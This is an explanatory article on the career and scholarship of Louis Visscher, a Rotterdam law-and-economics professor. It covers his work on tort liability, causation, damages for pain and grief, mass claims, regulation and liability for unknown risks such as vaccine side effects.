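# The career and work of Louis Visscher, law-and-economics scholar of tort law

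## Who is Louis Visscher, and what does a law-and-economics scholar of torts do?

Louis Visscher is a Dutch legal scholar who holds the chair of Legal Economic Analysis of Torts and Damages at Erasmus University Rotterdam. He is a member of the Rotterdam Institute of Law and Economics (RILE), part of the university's law school, Erasmus School of Law. He mainly studies tort law, the rules that decide when someone who harms another outside a contract must pay compensation. He approaches it through law and economics, the study of legal rules by their effects on behaviour and on total costs to society. When reading a judgment about a road accident, for example, a law-and-economics scholar asks the lawyer's usual question of whether the driver owes the cyclist money, but also how other drivers and cyclists will behave once they learn of the ruling.

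Some law-and-economics scholars work closer to economics and others closer to law. According to Erasmus School of Law's *Annual Report 2014*, Visscher belongs to the second group and applies economic ideas to legal topics to give policy makers recommendations. This means taking results that economists have already derived and working out what they imply for, say, an article of the Dutch Civil Code or a draft bill. The staff page of the European Master in Law and Economics (EMLE) lists many subjects on which Visscher has published, from international trade to criminal and labour law, but most of the work concerns torts and damages (the money a liable injurer pays the victim).

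### The economic view of tort law

In *Tort Damages*, a chapter for an encyclopedia of law and economics, Visscher (2008) briefly explains the theory on which the rest of his work depends. Driving, building and manufacturing create risks for other people. Someone who never has to pay for the resulting harm has little financial reason to take it into account. Economists call such a cost, borne by others, an externality. The prospect of paying damages shifts the cost back to the person who creates the risk.

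The aim, which Visscher takes from the American scholar Guido Calabresi, is to minimize the total of three kinds of cost. The first is the cost of accidents and of preventing them. The second arises when a loss falls on someone badly placed to bear it, which is why insurance and the spreading of risk matter. The third is the cost of lawyers, courts and handling claims, so a rule that prevents a few more accidents may not be worth having if it brings many more cases to court.

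An injurer can reduce the risk of an accident by raising the care level or lowering the activity level. The care level is how much precaution someone takes during an activity, and a driver raises it by slowing down or having the brakes checked. The activity level is how often or how much someone carries out a risky activity, and a driver lowers it by making fewer trips. A court can usually find out how fast a car was going but can hardly ever judge whether the trip was worth making, so the choice between the two main liability rules matters.

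Under negligence, an injurer is liable only for having taken less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, an injurer is liable for the harm caused, however careful he was. Negligence therefore needs a standard of care, and the economic standard is the Hand formula, the test that a precaution is required when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. It takes its name from Learned Hand, an American judge who stated it in 1947 in a case about a barge that had broken loose. As a formula, the law requires the precaution if

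B < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

For example, if a precaution costs 50 and reduces the chance of a loss of 10,000 from 2% to 1%, expected harm falls from 200 to 100, so the precaution is worth taking. If a second precaution cost 150 and removed the remaining 1% risk, it would prevent only 100 in expected harm, so under the formula an injurer who left it out would not be negligent.

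The table uses the same numbers to show how each rule affects an injurer who compares costs, assuming that courts apply the Hand formula correctly and award damages equal to the full loss.

| Expected cost per trip | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society | 200 | 150 |
| To the injurer under strict liability | 200 | 150 |
| To the injurer under negligence | 200 | 50 |

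Both rules lead the injurer to take the precaution, but they lead to different numbers of trips. Suppose a trip is worth 120 to the driver. Under strict liability the driver stays at home, because the trip costs 150. Under negligence a careful driver pays only the 50 for the precaution and makes the trip, while the potential victim bears the other 100. The trip leaves society 30 worse off. Visscher states the general result that under negligence injurers choose the right level of care but too high an activity level.

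Where only the injurer can influence the risk, that favours strict liability, as far as behaviour is concerned. But the victim can often reduce the risk too, for example by cycling with lights on, and a victim who always receives full compensation has no financial reason to do so. Strict liability then needs a defence under which a careless victim loses some or all of the claim. Negligence deals with this more simply, because a careful injurer pays nothing and the victim, who bears the loss, has good reason to avoid it. Neither rule gets both activity levels right, because only the party who bears the remaining loss weighs the full cost of each outing.

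Procedural costs also matter. If injurers take the required care, a negligence rule should produce fewer lawsuits, since their victims have no claim to bring. But judges have more to do under negligence, because they must set the standard of care and establish what the injurer did. Visscher notes that when judges can get this wrong, injurers may protect themselves by taking more care than is worthwhile.

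The amount of damages also matters, because strict liability depends on damages that cover the whole loss, while negligence can work with less. Suppose that, in the same illustration, courts award only 4,000 for the loss of 10,000. Under strict liability the injurer now expects to pay 80 without the precaution and 90 with it (50 for the precaution and 40 in damages), so he leaves it out. Under negligence he expects to pay 80 without the precaution but only 50 with it, since taking it frees him from liability, so he still takes it.

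Visscher adds a qualification from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, that courts may charge a negligent injurer only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. In the example, that harm is the extra 1% chance of an accident, worth 40 at the lower award. The injurer again saves money by skipping a precaution that costs 50, so negligence no longer provides a safety margin. How much victims receive, and for which losses, therefore affects how many accidents happen, which is why the title of Visscher's chair includes damages as well as torts.

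### A career at one university

Visscher earned degrees in economics (1993) and law (1994, *cum laude*) at Erasmus University Rotterdam, specialising in international economics and civil law respectively, and received a doctorate there on 3 November 2005. Roger Van den Bergh and Heico Kerkmeester supervised the dissertation, *Een rechtseconomische analyse van het Nederlandse onrechtmatigedaadsrecht* (2005). It analyses Dutch tort law from a law-and-economics perspective and argues, among other things, that weighing the cost of care against the losses it prevents fits well in that law.

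By 2008 Visscher was publishing in RILE's working paper series, and RILE's report on 2009 lists him as one of its three associate professors. He held that rank until his appointment to the chair, which Erasmus School of Law's *Annual Report 2013* dates to 1 December 2013. Dutch professors publicly accept a chair by giving an inaugural lecture. Visscher gave his, *Debated Damages* (2014), on 12 December 2014, about three disputed kinds of damages claim.

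The school called the new post "extraordinary professor" in English. In a later job advertisement, AcademicTransfer's *Associate professor of Law and Economics (Rechtseconomie) (1 fte)* (2019), it appears as an "Endowed Chair". Both are common translations of the Dutch *bijzonder hoogleraar*. An outside body, such as a foundation or a charity, typically sets up or pays for such a chair, whereas an ordinary chair is one of the university's own posts. Many endowed chairs are part-time. Rotterdam School of Management's *Inaugural Address* (2015) announced one in business and human rights, with Amnesty International's Dutch branch as a sponsor. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reported on another, which the university created with the Rotterdam court for a judge who would fill it one day a week.

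Visscher had worked at RILE for years when he was appointed and was its director at the time, so he was not a visitor from practice. RILE's *Activities Report 2014* still lists him as director. From the report on 2015 and 2016 onwards, RILE lists Michael Faure as director and Visscher as vice-director, posts they still held in 2019. Faure, a professor of comparative private law and economics, is also a regular co-author of Visscher's.

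### RILE and the European master

Van den Bergh, one of the dissertation's two supervisors, founded RILE in 2000. He came to Rotterdam in 1998 to take up what RILE calls Europe's first full professorship in law and economics, and he retired in 2018, according to Law & Economics LAB's *Prof. Emeritus Roger Van den Bergh*. RILE had eight academic staff, from assistant professor upwards, and nine doctoral students in 2009, and about 22 staff members and 20 doctoral students in 2019. The 2019 job advertisement describes a group with eight chairs and a strong interest in legal policy that sees its task as showing other lawyers that economic analysis is useful. That description fits Visscher's preference for the legal side of the field.

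RILE also leads EMLE, a master's programme that several universities teach jointly and that entered its thirtieth academic year in October 2019. Visscher was its director then. As RILE's *Activities Report 2019* describes it, the programme had ten partners:

- in western and southern Europe, Rotterdam, Ghent, Aix-Marseille, Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and LUMSA in Rome;
- in central Europe, Hamburg, Vienna and the Warsaw School of Economics;
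- outside Europe, Haifa and the Indira Gandhi Institute of Development Research in Mumbai.

The year has three terms, and students move between universities. In the first term, at Hamburg, Haifa or Rotterdam, they all take the same five courses, including Economic Analysis of Private Law. They choose a specialisation later. The European Commission has supported the programme since 2004 under Erasmus Mundus, its scheme for joint international degrees. The grant for the four academic years from 2018 to 2022 was almost €1.8 million.

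### Teaching, editing and outside roles

Visscher teaches in the EMLE course Economic Analysis of Private Law and has recorded lectures on game theory and risk for the programme's microeconomics course. He also coordinates the Rotterdam moot court, where students argue a case as if before judges. An earlier EMLE course, Economic Analysis of Torts and Insurance, was even closer to his research. RILE's *Activities report 2012-2013* lists him as its only lecturer in both autumns it covers.

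Visscher teaches law and economics to law bachelor students in Rotterdam, most of whom will never specialise in it. In 2009 RILE began teaching third-year students an introductory course in Dutch on markets, market failures and the legal remedies, with Visscher as one of the two teachers. He now coordinates and co-teaches Law, Economics and Society, a first-year bachelor course at Erasmus University Rotterdam. He also gives two lectures a year on the economics of liability and damages in the minor *Dood en Letsel* ("Death and Injury"), where he was already a guest lecturer in 2009.

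For a long time Visscher coordinated the *mr.drs.-programma*, in which students earn degrees in both economics and law in six years. He had studied both subjects himself. By the end of 2013, 300 students had completed the programme during his time as coordinator, and about 450 were enrolled.

Visscher also teaches outside the Rotterdam curriculum. His teaching at the Dutch Academy for Legislation in The Hague, where he lectured as early as March 2009, brings the economic view of liability to lawyers who draft legislation for the government. In Curaçao, a Caribbean country within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, he taught a course in law and economics in 2025 and one on law and behaviour in 2026, each with an online introduction and lectures on the island.

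Visscher is also an editor of *Aansprakelijkheid, Verzekering & Schade* (AV&S), a Dutch journal from Wolters Kluwer on liability, insurance and damage. He writes for it regularly, including two contributions in 2026. He leads the liability and insurance programme at the Ius Commune research school in Maastricht, in which several law faculties take part. He has also advised on research for the Dutch Ministry of Justice. In July 2009 he joined an advisory committee of its research centre, the WODC, and he later chaired the committee that oversaw a study of how crime victims fare when they seek damages.

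Erasmus University Rotterdam publishes the periods for which it has approved its staff's outside work. For Visscher these run from April 2024 to April 2027 for AV&S, from November 2025 to November 2028 for the Academy for Legislation, and from December 2025 to December 2028 for Ius Commune. The university renews its approvals, so a role may have begun before the first date listed. An earlier entry in the university's register of outside work, *Nevenwerk Detail*, lists approvals for the Academy and Ius Commune that began in late 2022, and Visscher already held the AV&S editorship and the Ius Commune post in 2013.

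## What did Visscher argue about Dutch tort law and damages?

Visscher's 2005 dissertation applies the economics of accidents to the text of the Dutch Civil Code. Article 6:162 lists three kinds of unlawful act: infringing someone's right, breaking a statutory duty, and breaching the unwritten rules of proper conduct. Visscher asked whether each has its own rationale or whether negligence ultimately decides every case. He then examined the other elements of a claim in the same way, including fault, causation, and the amount of damages.

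Dutch legal writers usually give tort law the goals of compensating victims, preventing harm and spreading losses. Visscher argued that the economic aim of minimising total accident costs includes prevention and loss spreading, with compensation as a means to both. Faure and Visscher (2017), in *Rechtseconomie en privaatrecht in de Lage Landen*, describe a simple starting model with one injurer and one victim, in which only the injurer's care matters. Later versions add the victim's care, both parties' activity levels and insurance.

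Lawyers often reply that law is also about justice and fairness. Faure and Visscher accept this up to a point. An economist can predict how a rule will affect behaviour without claiming that every inefficient rule must be abolished, and politicians may keep such a rule because they prefer how it distributes money. Economic analysis can then show the cost of that choice. The dissertation's proposals are therefore best read as applying only if the goal is to minimise the total cost of accidents.

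Visscher concluded that many of the existing strict liabilities in Dutch tort law fit the economic framework, as does the Dutch approach to negligence. He mostly criticized what happens after a court has found an act unlawful. He considered damages for fatal accidents much too low. He also objected to the way courts decide which losses they can reasonably attribute to the injurer, because he thought many of the factors they use were irrelevant or misplaced. His 2008 chapter *Tort Damages* helps to explain this objection. Visscher notes there that injurers have too little reason to be careful if they pay only for losses they could foresee, so it makes sense that they must pay in full even when the victim was unusually frail.

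### Causation and the "relativity" requirement

Visscher also wanted to restore a doctrine that Dutch lawyers call Demogue-Besier, after a French jurist and a Dutch advocate-general. It requires that the loss result from whatever made the act unlawful. In *Wrongfulness as a Necessary Cause of the Losses*, Visscher (2011) quotes Besier's example of someone who hunts without a licence. The hunter breaks the law but does not owe compensation for every loss the gun causes, because the missing licence may have made no difference.

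Most Dutch writers reject the doctrine, but Visscher argues that they misread it. They ask what would have happened if the law had permitted the injurer's conduct. The loss would have been the same, so on that reading no one would ever be liable. The right question is what would have happened if the injurer had obeyed the rule, and Visscher finds that Dutch courts generally ask it. In a 1959 case, the Dutch railways had built a transformer station 3.30 metres closer to a hotel than the building regulations allowed, and the station spoiled the hotel's view. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned that a station at the legal distance would have spoiled it just as much.

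Sometimes it is unclear which lawful act a court should compare the defendant's conduct with. If a driver without a licence causes an accident, the court could ask what would have happened if the driver had had a licence or had stayed at home. Visscher argues that this depends on which conduct the law prohibits. Someone who never obtained a licence should not be driving at all, so the comparison is with staying at home, which in effect makes the driver strictly liable. Someone who merely left the licence at home can argue that the accident would have happened even if they had carried it.

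The purpose of a rule is also central to the "relativity" requirement in article 6:163 of the Civil Code. An injurer owes nothing if the rule he broke does not serve to protect against the loss as the victim suffered it. Den Hollander (2016), in *De relativiteit van wettelijke normen*, points out that Dutch law mixes this requirement with a second version, based on the words of article 6:162, that the act must be unlawful towards the victim in particular.

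Visscher concludes in his dissertation that article 6:163 can be abolished. His work on causation and damages suggests two reasons. The causal test already excludes many claims that have little to do with the rule that was broken, such as those against Besier's hunter. And if a court leaves out losses that the breach did cause, the injurer no longer has to pay for the full harm and so has less reason to take care.

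Lawyers who want to keep the requirement worry about unlimited claims. Van der Kooij (2020) explains in *Relativiteit, causaliteit en toerekening van schade* that Dutch law does not give a claim to everyone who suffers a loss from someone else's breach. Den Hollander adds in a dissertation that courts need a normative argument to connect the rule with the victim's interest. When the rule is statutory, they must first consider how far they, rather than the legislature, should decide whom it protects.

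In *Duwbak Linda*, a case the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2004, a barge sank and damaged someone else's property after an inspector had wrongly certified it as sound. The causal test would not have protected the State from liability, since a proper inspection could have kept the barge out of service. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the inspection rules served the safety of shipping in general and did not protect the property of an unlimited group of third parties. Without article 6:163, which is still in force, a court would need another ground for that result. Under Visscher's own test, a court must also consider a rule's purpose whenever it has to choose the lawful alternative, so deleting the article would move part of the question to causation.

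### What happens when victims recover only part of their loss

*Tort Damages* starts from full compensation but does not require perfect measurement in every case. If an injurer cannot know beforehand exactly how much harm he will do, damages that are right on average give him the same reason to be careful as exact damages would. A court can therefore award what a competent garage would charge to repair a car, even if the owner repairs it himself. Damages that are consistently too low are a bigger problem than errors in individual cases.

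In the earlier example, a precaution costing 50 halved an expected loss of 200. When victims recovered only 40% of their loss, taking the precaution no longer saved the injurer money under strict liability, but it still did under the usual model of negligence.

In his 2011 article, Visscher challenges this supposed advantage of negligence by developing Kahan's qualification about harm that proper care would not have prevented. Mark Grady, another American scholar, had made the same point before Kahan. In Kahan's example, a cricket field must have a fence ten feet high. If the fence is an inch too low, the owner is liable for balls that pass through the missing inch, but not for balls that would have cleared a proper fence.

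The table applies this to the precaution, with θ as the share of the loss that victims recover.

| Rule | Expected damages saved by taking the precaution | Share above which the precaution pays |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100θ | 50% |
| Negligence, usual model | 200θ | 25% |
| Negligence, if the lack of care must have caused the loss | 100θ | 50% |

The article proves the point for care that can vary by small steps. Let C(x) be the cost of care level x, L(x) the expected loss at that level, and x* the level at which C(x) + L(x) is lowest. A strictly liable injurer who pays only the share θ minimises

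C(x) + θL(x),

and so chooses less care than x*. With the causal requirement, an injurer who takes less care than x* under negligence faces

C(x) + θ[L(x) − L(x*)].

The term θL(x*) does not depend on what the injurer does, so subtracting it does not change which level of care is cheapest. The injurer therefore takes the same inadequate care under both rules. Visscher's article subtracts L(x*) rather than θL(x*), which looks like a slip, but the result holds either way. In this version any shortfall in damages reduces care, whereas in the example the injurer has only two options and a small shortfall does not change the level of care.

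The same reasoning applies to injurers who are too poor to pay for the whole loss. Economists had thought that a negligence rule worked better for these injurers, because taking care frees them from all liability. Visscher replies that a careless injurer risks less than economists assumed, so the benefit of taking care is smaller.

The argument depends on what courts do, and Visscher supports it with judgments from the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and the United States. In 2008, for example, Belgium's highest court considered an accident involving a drunk driver whose car was uninsured and unregistered. The lower court had held the driver liable because he should not have been on the road. The highest court told it to ask whether the accident would have happened in the same way with a sober driver and a car that met the rules. Such cases show that the causation requirement exists, but not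 how often courts apply it correctly. Visscher acknowledges that if judges wrongly blame negligence for losses it did not cause, some of the extra pressure to be careful may return.

The article also corrects Visscher's own earlier work, citing his 1998 essay on Dutch traffic liability as an example of the usual view. Faure and Visscher take the same view in a footnote to *The Role of Experts in Assessing Damages* (2010), where they write that negligence does not strictly require full compensation.

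### *Debated Damages*: putting a price on pain and grief

If damages must reflect the whole loss, they must cover pain and suffering, which have no market price. In the 2014 inaugural lecture, Visscher proposed measuring them in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit from health economics. One year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a state no better than death counts as 0. Damages are then

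fall in quality of life × number of years × value of one QALY.

Suppose an injury lowers someone's quality of life from 1 to 0.9 for 20 years. The victim loses 2 QALYs, and if a QALY is worth €50,000 (an illustrative figure), damages would be €100,000. In the lecture, Visscher applied the method to injuries such as fractures, the loss of an eye and deafness in young children, and concluded that Dutch awards were too low.

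Visscher had developed the idea with Vaia Karapanou. In *Towards a Better Assessment of Pain and Suffering Damages*, Karapanou and Visscher (2010) compared awards in several European countries with the amounts that a conservative value per QALY would produce, and found the awards too low there as well. Awards also differ greatly within countries, which they attribute to the lack of a yardstick. In *Non-pecuniary Losses in the Economic Analysis of Torts*, Visscher and Karapanou (2015) call QALYs a "non-arbitrary basis" for damages. This claim is more convincing for the ranking of injuries than for the amounts, because doubling the value of a QALY doubles every award. The finding that awards are too low therefore depends on the value chosen.

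Some economists object to paying victims for such losses at all. Mulder explains in *Schadevergoeding simpelweg een kwestie van verzekeren* that a badly injured person may enjoy money less than before, so compensation arrives when it is worth least to them. On this view, people would not choose to insure themselves against pain, and tort law should not force such insurance on them. However, an injurer who does not pay for pain has less reason to avoid causing it. Karapanou and Visscher (2010) suggest in *Quality Adjusted Life Years as a Way Out of the Impasse* that QALYs can resolve this conflict between insurance and prevention. The value of a QALY can be based on what people would pay to protect their health before anyone is hurt, so it does not depend on how much a victim enjoys money afterwards. This is a good answer if the aim is prevention, though it does not make the money more useful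 to the victim.

QALYs also raise a question of fairness. An older victim would receive less than a young one for the same permanent injury because they have fewer years left. Critics in health policy similarly object that QALYs count the years of people with disabilities for less from the outset. The law can hardly avoid putting a price on health, though many people dislike doing so. Faure and Visscher observe that a speed limit of 5 km/h would probably prevent all fatal road accidents, but that society finds this too expensive.

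The idea has reached legal practice to some extent. In 2015 Visscher wrote an essay on the proper level of these damages for the *ANWB Smartengeldgids*, the guide Dutch personal injury lawyers use to look up past awards. Colleagues at his law school have since drawn up a list of suitable amounts for different kinds of injury. English and Irish guidelines were important models for the list, according to Erasmus School of Law's *Draft Rotterdam Scale published for consultation*.

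### Damages for relatives

The lecture's second subject was "affection damages", money for the grief of people whose relative dies or suffers a serious injury. Dutch law did not then allow them in ordinary accident cases. After a fatal accident, the injurer mainly owed funeral costs and dependants' lost financial support, so killing someone could cost less than injuring them. Visscher had made a similar complaint about fatal accidents in his dissertation. He welcomed a draft bill that would introduce affection damages but argued that its amounts were too low.

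Relatives have been able to claim these damages since 1 January 2019. A decree of April 2018 set fixed amounts of €12,500 to €20,000 per relative, depending partly on whether the victim died and whether a crime was involved. Courts therefore do not have to measure each relative's grief, which fits the preference in *Tort Damages* for standard sums that are cheap to apply. But standard sums provide the right incentive only if they are correct on average, and Visscher objected to the level of the Dutch amounts.

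### Small losses to many people

The lecture also dealt with losses that are small for each victim but large in total. In *Mass Damages in the Netherlands*, Faure and Visscher imagine a group of mobile phone companies that illegally fix prices and overcharge a customer by €50 a year for six years. Few people would go to court over €300. But if 10,000 customers are in the same position, the companies have taken €3 million and can expect to keep it. Economists use the term "rational apathy" for each victim's sensible decision to do nothing, which leaves the law unable to deter the companies.

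At the time of the lecture, Dutch organisations could sue on behalf of a group but could not claim damages for it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal could make a collective settlement binding on all victims, but only if the defendant had agreed to settle. Visscher welcomed a 2014 draft bill that would allow collective claims for damages, though he doubted that its procedure was the best one.

In a later chapter, Faure and Visscher explain that the draft required several attempts at settlement before a court could decide, which made the procedure slow and expensive. It also covered only victims who signed up. Since people who do not bother to sue may not bother to sign up either, Faure and Visscher preferred to include everyone who does not opt out. Some victims would still never collect their money, but the two argued that the defendant should not get it back, because deterrence depends more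 on the injurer paying the right total than on each victim receiving exactly the right amount.

Collective claims also carry risks. No single victim has much reason to supervise the lawyer, who may accept a poor settlement that comes with a good fee. In some American cases, victims received discount coupons of little value while the lawyers' fees were based on the coupons' total value. Defendants may also settle weak claims to avoid costs and bad publicity. Faure and Visscher found the evidence inconclusive on how often these problems occur. They still wanted courts to check settlements and organisations to compete for the right to represent victims. They were therefore wary of a later draft in which the court would appoint one "exclusive representative", and they criticised it for no longer letting victims opt out after seeing a settlement.

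The Netherlands adopted the law in March 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. It allows collective claims for damages and keeps the exclusive representative. It generally binds victims in the Netherlands unless they opt out, and it gives them another chance after a settlement, as Faure and Visscher had wanted.

### Can victims bring a claim at all?

In the 2011 model, θ can also stand for the chance that an injurer has to pay. If only 40% of victims bring a successful claim, the injurer expects to pay as much as if all of them recovered 40% of their loss. So access to court affects accidents in the same way as the level of damages. *Tort Damages* suggests that injurers should therefore sometimes pay part of the victim's legal costs. But lawsuits are also costly to society, so having more of them is not always better.

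Visscher's recent articles, as listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, cover several ways to bring or pay for a claim. In a 2024 article, he and Paul Aubrecht apply law and economics to arbitration in tort cases, where a private arbitrator replaces the court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. But an arbitration clause that a customer must accept before any accident may also rule out a collective claim, and when decisions are confidential, other injurers learn little about the care they should take.

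In a 2026 article, Visscher and Adrian Cordina examine Europe's reluctance to accept litigation funding, in which an outside investor pays for a case in return for a share of the proceeds. Visscher had worked on the subject with Jef De Mot and Faure for a 2016 meeting of Dutch procedural lawyers. Funding can overcome rational apathy when a claim is strong but the victim cannot bear the financial risk. The article's subtitle refers to tensions between private and public interests. One such tension is that investors choose cases for their expected return, which may differ from their value in preventing harm.

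Legal aid can support cases that no investor would fund. In another 2026 article, Faure and Visscher argue that subsidised legal aid is worth its cost. According to Erasmus School of Law's summary, they argue that justice is a public good that the market will not provide, so the merit of a case should count as well as the applicant's income. The Dutch government had recently decided to spend an extra €30 million a year on legal aid, which will pay for higher fees for legal aid lawyers and mediators, according to its *Additional funding for legal aid as early as 2026* (2025). Faure and Visscher's proposal concerns which cases should qualify, and it would require someone to judge the strength of a case before a court has heard it. Their chapter on mass claims mentions research in which cases with legal aid took longer to close, possibly because clients who do not pay their lawyer have less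 reason to check the work.

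## When does Visscher prefer liability, and when regulation or public money?

Legal aid, collective claims and litigation funding help victims go to court after harm has happened. The state can also act before harm occurs through safety regulation, by setting rules of conduct and enforcing them with permits, inspections and fines. In 1984 the American economist Steven Shavell proposed four criteria for choosing between regulation and liability. Visscher uses them as the starting point for his own work on the subject.

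The first criterion is information. A government can study a danger once and pass the result on to every firm through its rules. If each firm had to do the research itself, many would wait for a competitor to pay for it.

The second is whether the injurer can pay. A firm with €1 million in assets can lose only that much, even if it could cause €10 million in harm, and some firms put risky activities in a separate company for this reason. A regulator can withhold a permit until the firm takes precautions. Fines also deter at lower amounts than damages, as Visscher shows with an example from Shavell. Someone gains €50 by breaking a rule, and the breach causes harm in 20% of cases. If the state catches 30% of offenders, a fine of about €167 cancels the gain. If 30% of victims succeed in holding the offender liable, damages must reach about €833, because the offender pays only when harm occurs.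 An offender who owns €500 could pay the fine in full but not the damages, so the fine would deter them more.

The third criterion is whether victims sue. They may not if damage to their health appears years later, when the maker no longer exists or nobody can prove the cause. Liability does better on the fourth criterion, the cost of running the system, because courts cost money only when someone brings a claim, whereas inspectors also visit firms that follow the rules.

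In *Geoorloofde maar gezondheidsbedreigende producten en diensten*, Visscher, Faure and Weber apply the four criteria to lawful products and services that can damage health. Three favour regulation, so they conclude that regulation should come first. Visscher reaches the same conclusion about implants and other medical devices in *Een rechtseconomische visie op regulering van en aansprakelijkheid voor ongeschikte medische hulpzaken*, written after a congress in November 2019. A doctor may rarely or never see a particular device fail, but a national register of implants can combine the experience of many hospitals. Neither article estimates how much harm regulation prevents or what it costs, so the ranking depends on a judgment of how much each criterion matters.

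### Why regulation needs liability as well

Shavell's criteria assume that regulators serve the public interest, but industries lobby them. Lobbying works best when a group can organise easily and the public would find it hard to learn what is going on. Both conditions often hold for large manufacturers. Faure, Visscher and Weber, in *'Smart instrument mixes' voor de aanpak van legale maar gezondheid bedreigende producten* (2018), cite research showing that the asbestos industry held off Dutch regulation for years. They also describe "grandfather clauses", which apply strict new rules only to newcomers and so protect existing firms from competition.

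Regulation can also fail for reasons other than lobbying. A multinational may understand its production process better than the government does, and rules can become outdated. A government that earns tax revenue from tobacco or alcohol also has a reason to regulate them leniently.

Visscher and his co-authors therefore treat regulation as a minimum. A firm that has followed the rules can still be liable if a court finds that it should have done more. Judges decide individual cases and are harder to lobby than a legislature. The 2018 chapter gives the example of bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic gun fire almost like an automatic one. They were legal when a gunman killed concertgoers in Las Vegas in October 2017, but victims and relatives still sued the makers for negligence. The authors thought the gun lobby might well have kept the rules too weak, in which case liability could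 help correct them. However, they acknowledged that industries also lobby over liability, for example by opposing strict liability or asking for a cap on damages. If the legislature weakens a liability rule, even an independent judge must apply the weaker rule and so offers little protection.

The authors are less certain about liability for firms that break a safety rule. In theory a breach should not always lead to liability, because the precaution may cost a particular firm more than the legislature assumed. But working out that cost in every case is expensive, so they also see advantages in the common practice of treating a breach as enough for liability.

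For harmful products and medical devices, Visscher generally prefers strict liability to negligence. A maker usually knows more about its product than a judge, and it can spread the cost of claims over its customers through the price. Strict liability also encourages precautions that no court could check, such as a surgeon's concentration during an operation. Visscher would hold makers strictly liable for defective devices, and doctors or hospitals strictly liable for using sound devices wrongly. A patient who walks on a new hip too early would still lose some or all of the claim.

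Negligence is the fallback where lobbying has blocked strict liability or capped damages. Visscher and colleagues write that negligence works better than strict liability under a cap. But Visscher's 2011 argument about causation, which their article cites in a footnote about insolvent injurers, implies that a cap would weaken negligence too.

In the article on devices, Visscher adds that patients as a group eventually pay under any of these rules. Stricter regulation and wider liability both raise the price of care, and therefore health insurance premiums. Without liability, injured patients or their insurers bear the loss. Patients as a group therefore benefit from keeping the total cost low. However, an individual patient with a failed implant also cares a great deal about who pays.

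### Risks that nobody knew about

Regulation and liability are both harder to design when the risk is unknown, meaning that nobody knew of the danger when the product was sold or the act was done. Faure, Visscher and Weber (2016) examine this problem in *Liability for Unknown Risks*. A firm can do research to discover such dangers, and the prospect of liability gives it a reason to do so. This is an objection to some economists' argument that liability for unknown risks cannot make anyone more careful, since people cannot take precautions against a danger they have never heard of.

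Research can also cost more than it is worth. It pays off if it reveals a danger that the firm can then reduce, or if it shows that the firm can drop some of its existing precautions. In symbols, research is worthwhile if

R < (q₁ × G₁) + (q₂ × G₂),

where R is the cost of the research. The chance that the product proves more dangerous than expected is q₁, and G₁ is the resulting saving in total accident costs (precautions plus expected harm) once the firm takes more care. The chance that it proves safer is q₂, and G₂ is the saving from taking less care. A risk counts as knowable if the research needed to find it would have passed this test.

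Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product has a hidden defect. The defect would cause €15 million in harm, which a precaution costing €5 million would prevent, so finding it saves €10 million. There is also a 30% chance that an existing precaution costing €1 million is useless. The expected benefit of research is €2.3 million, so a study costing €1.5 million is worth doing.

The table compares the maker's expected costs under three rules, on top of what it already spends on safety.

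| Rule | Without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €3.0 million | €2.2 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the maker knew | €0 | €2.2 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the maker should have known | €3.0 million | €2.2 million |

If courts consider only what the maker actually knew, the maker's cheapest option is to do no research. Faure and colleagues therefore argue that negligence should depend on what the maker should have known. Strict liability gives the same incentive to do research without requiring a judge to work out which research was worthwhile.

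If the study instead costs €3 million, it is no longer worth doing, so the risk counts as unknowable. A strictly liable maker will not do the study, since that would raise its expected costs to €3.7 million. But it still faces €3 million in expected damages for a danger it had no good way of finding. If the product earns less than that, the maker will keep it off the market, even if the benefit to users is much larger than the harm.

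Liability for unknown risks can therefore prompt useful research but also block useful products. A firm may even keep selling an old product with known dangers instead of a new one that is safer overall, because the new one might have undiscovered dangers. The authors conclude that no single rule suits every case. They advise more caution with this kind of liability when a product, such as a new cancer drug, serves an important goal, because delaying it does more harm.

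They also see a role for regulators, who can do research for a whole industry. But firms often notice signs of a new danger first, and a firm that expects to be sued may keep quiet. The 2018 chapter suggests giving a firm partial immunity from liability if it shares what it finds with the regulator. Insurance is also difficult, because insurers normally base premiums on past losses. Insurers can charge extra for the uncertainty, or firms can agree to share each other's losses afterwards, as operators in the nuclear industry do.

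### The development-risk defence

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it includes a development-risk defence for unknown risks. A producer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation. The directive let member states remove this defence. According to the 2016 article, only Luxembourg and Finland had removed it in full, while Spain had removed it for food and medicines and France for products derived from the human body.

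Faure and colleagues would accept the defence only if the research needed to find the danger would have cost more than its expected benefit. This would sometimes be stricter than a test of existing knowledge, because a large drug company might have to investigate a danger that science had not yet identified. It could also be more lenient, because a small firm might escape liability for a danger described in specialist journals if keeping up with them cost more than it was worth.

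### The Covid-19 vaccines

Visscher applied these ideas in October 2020, after Dutch media reported that the government would help pay claims over side effects of Covid-19 vaccines. GroenLinks, a green left-wing party, objected that profit-making drug companies were getting off too lightly. Visscher (2020) defended the plan, with conditions, in *Over vaccins en immuniteit tegen aansprakelijkheid*, an opinion article in AV&S.

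Visscher argued that vaccine makers should remain strictly liable for dangers they know about and for those they could and should have discovered. This preserves their incentive to take care and do worthwhile research. The state should take over liability only for unknowable dangers. If society wants vaccines sooner than normal testing allows, it should also bear the resulting costs.

Visscher's main worry was that liability would lead makers to delay a vaccine or never sell it. A company can be liable for the harm a vaccine causes, but not for the deaths caused by keeping it off the market. He cites an American whooping-cough vaccine from the 1980s that each year saved about 413 lives and caused brain damage in 25 people. The maker withdrew it because of liability for the side effects. Whooping cough itself can also cause brain damage, and Visscher notes that such symptoms do not necessarily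 make a vaccine defective. The 2016 article gives a second American example, in which makers would sell a swine-flu vaccine only after the federal government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuit.

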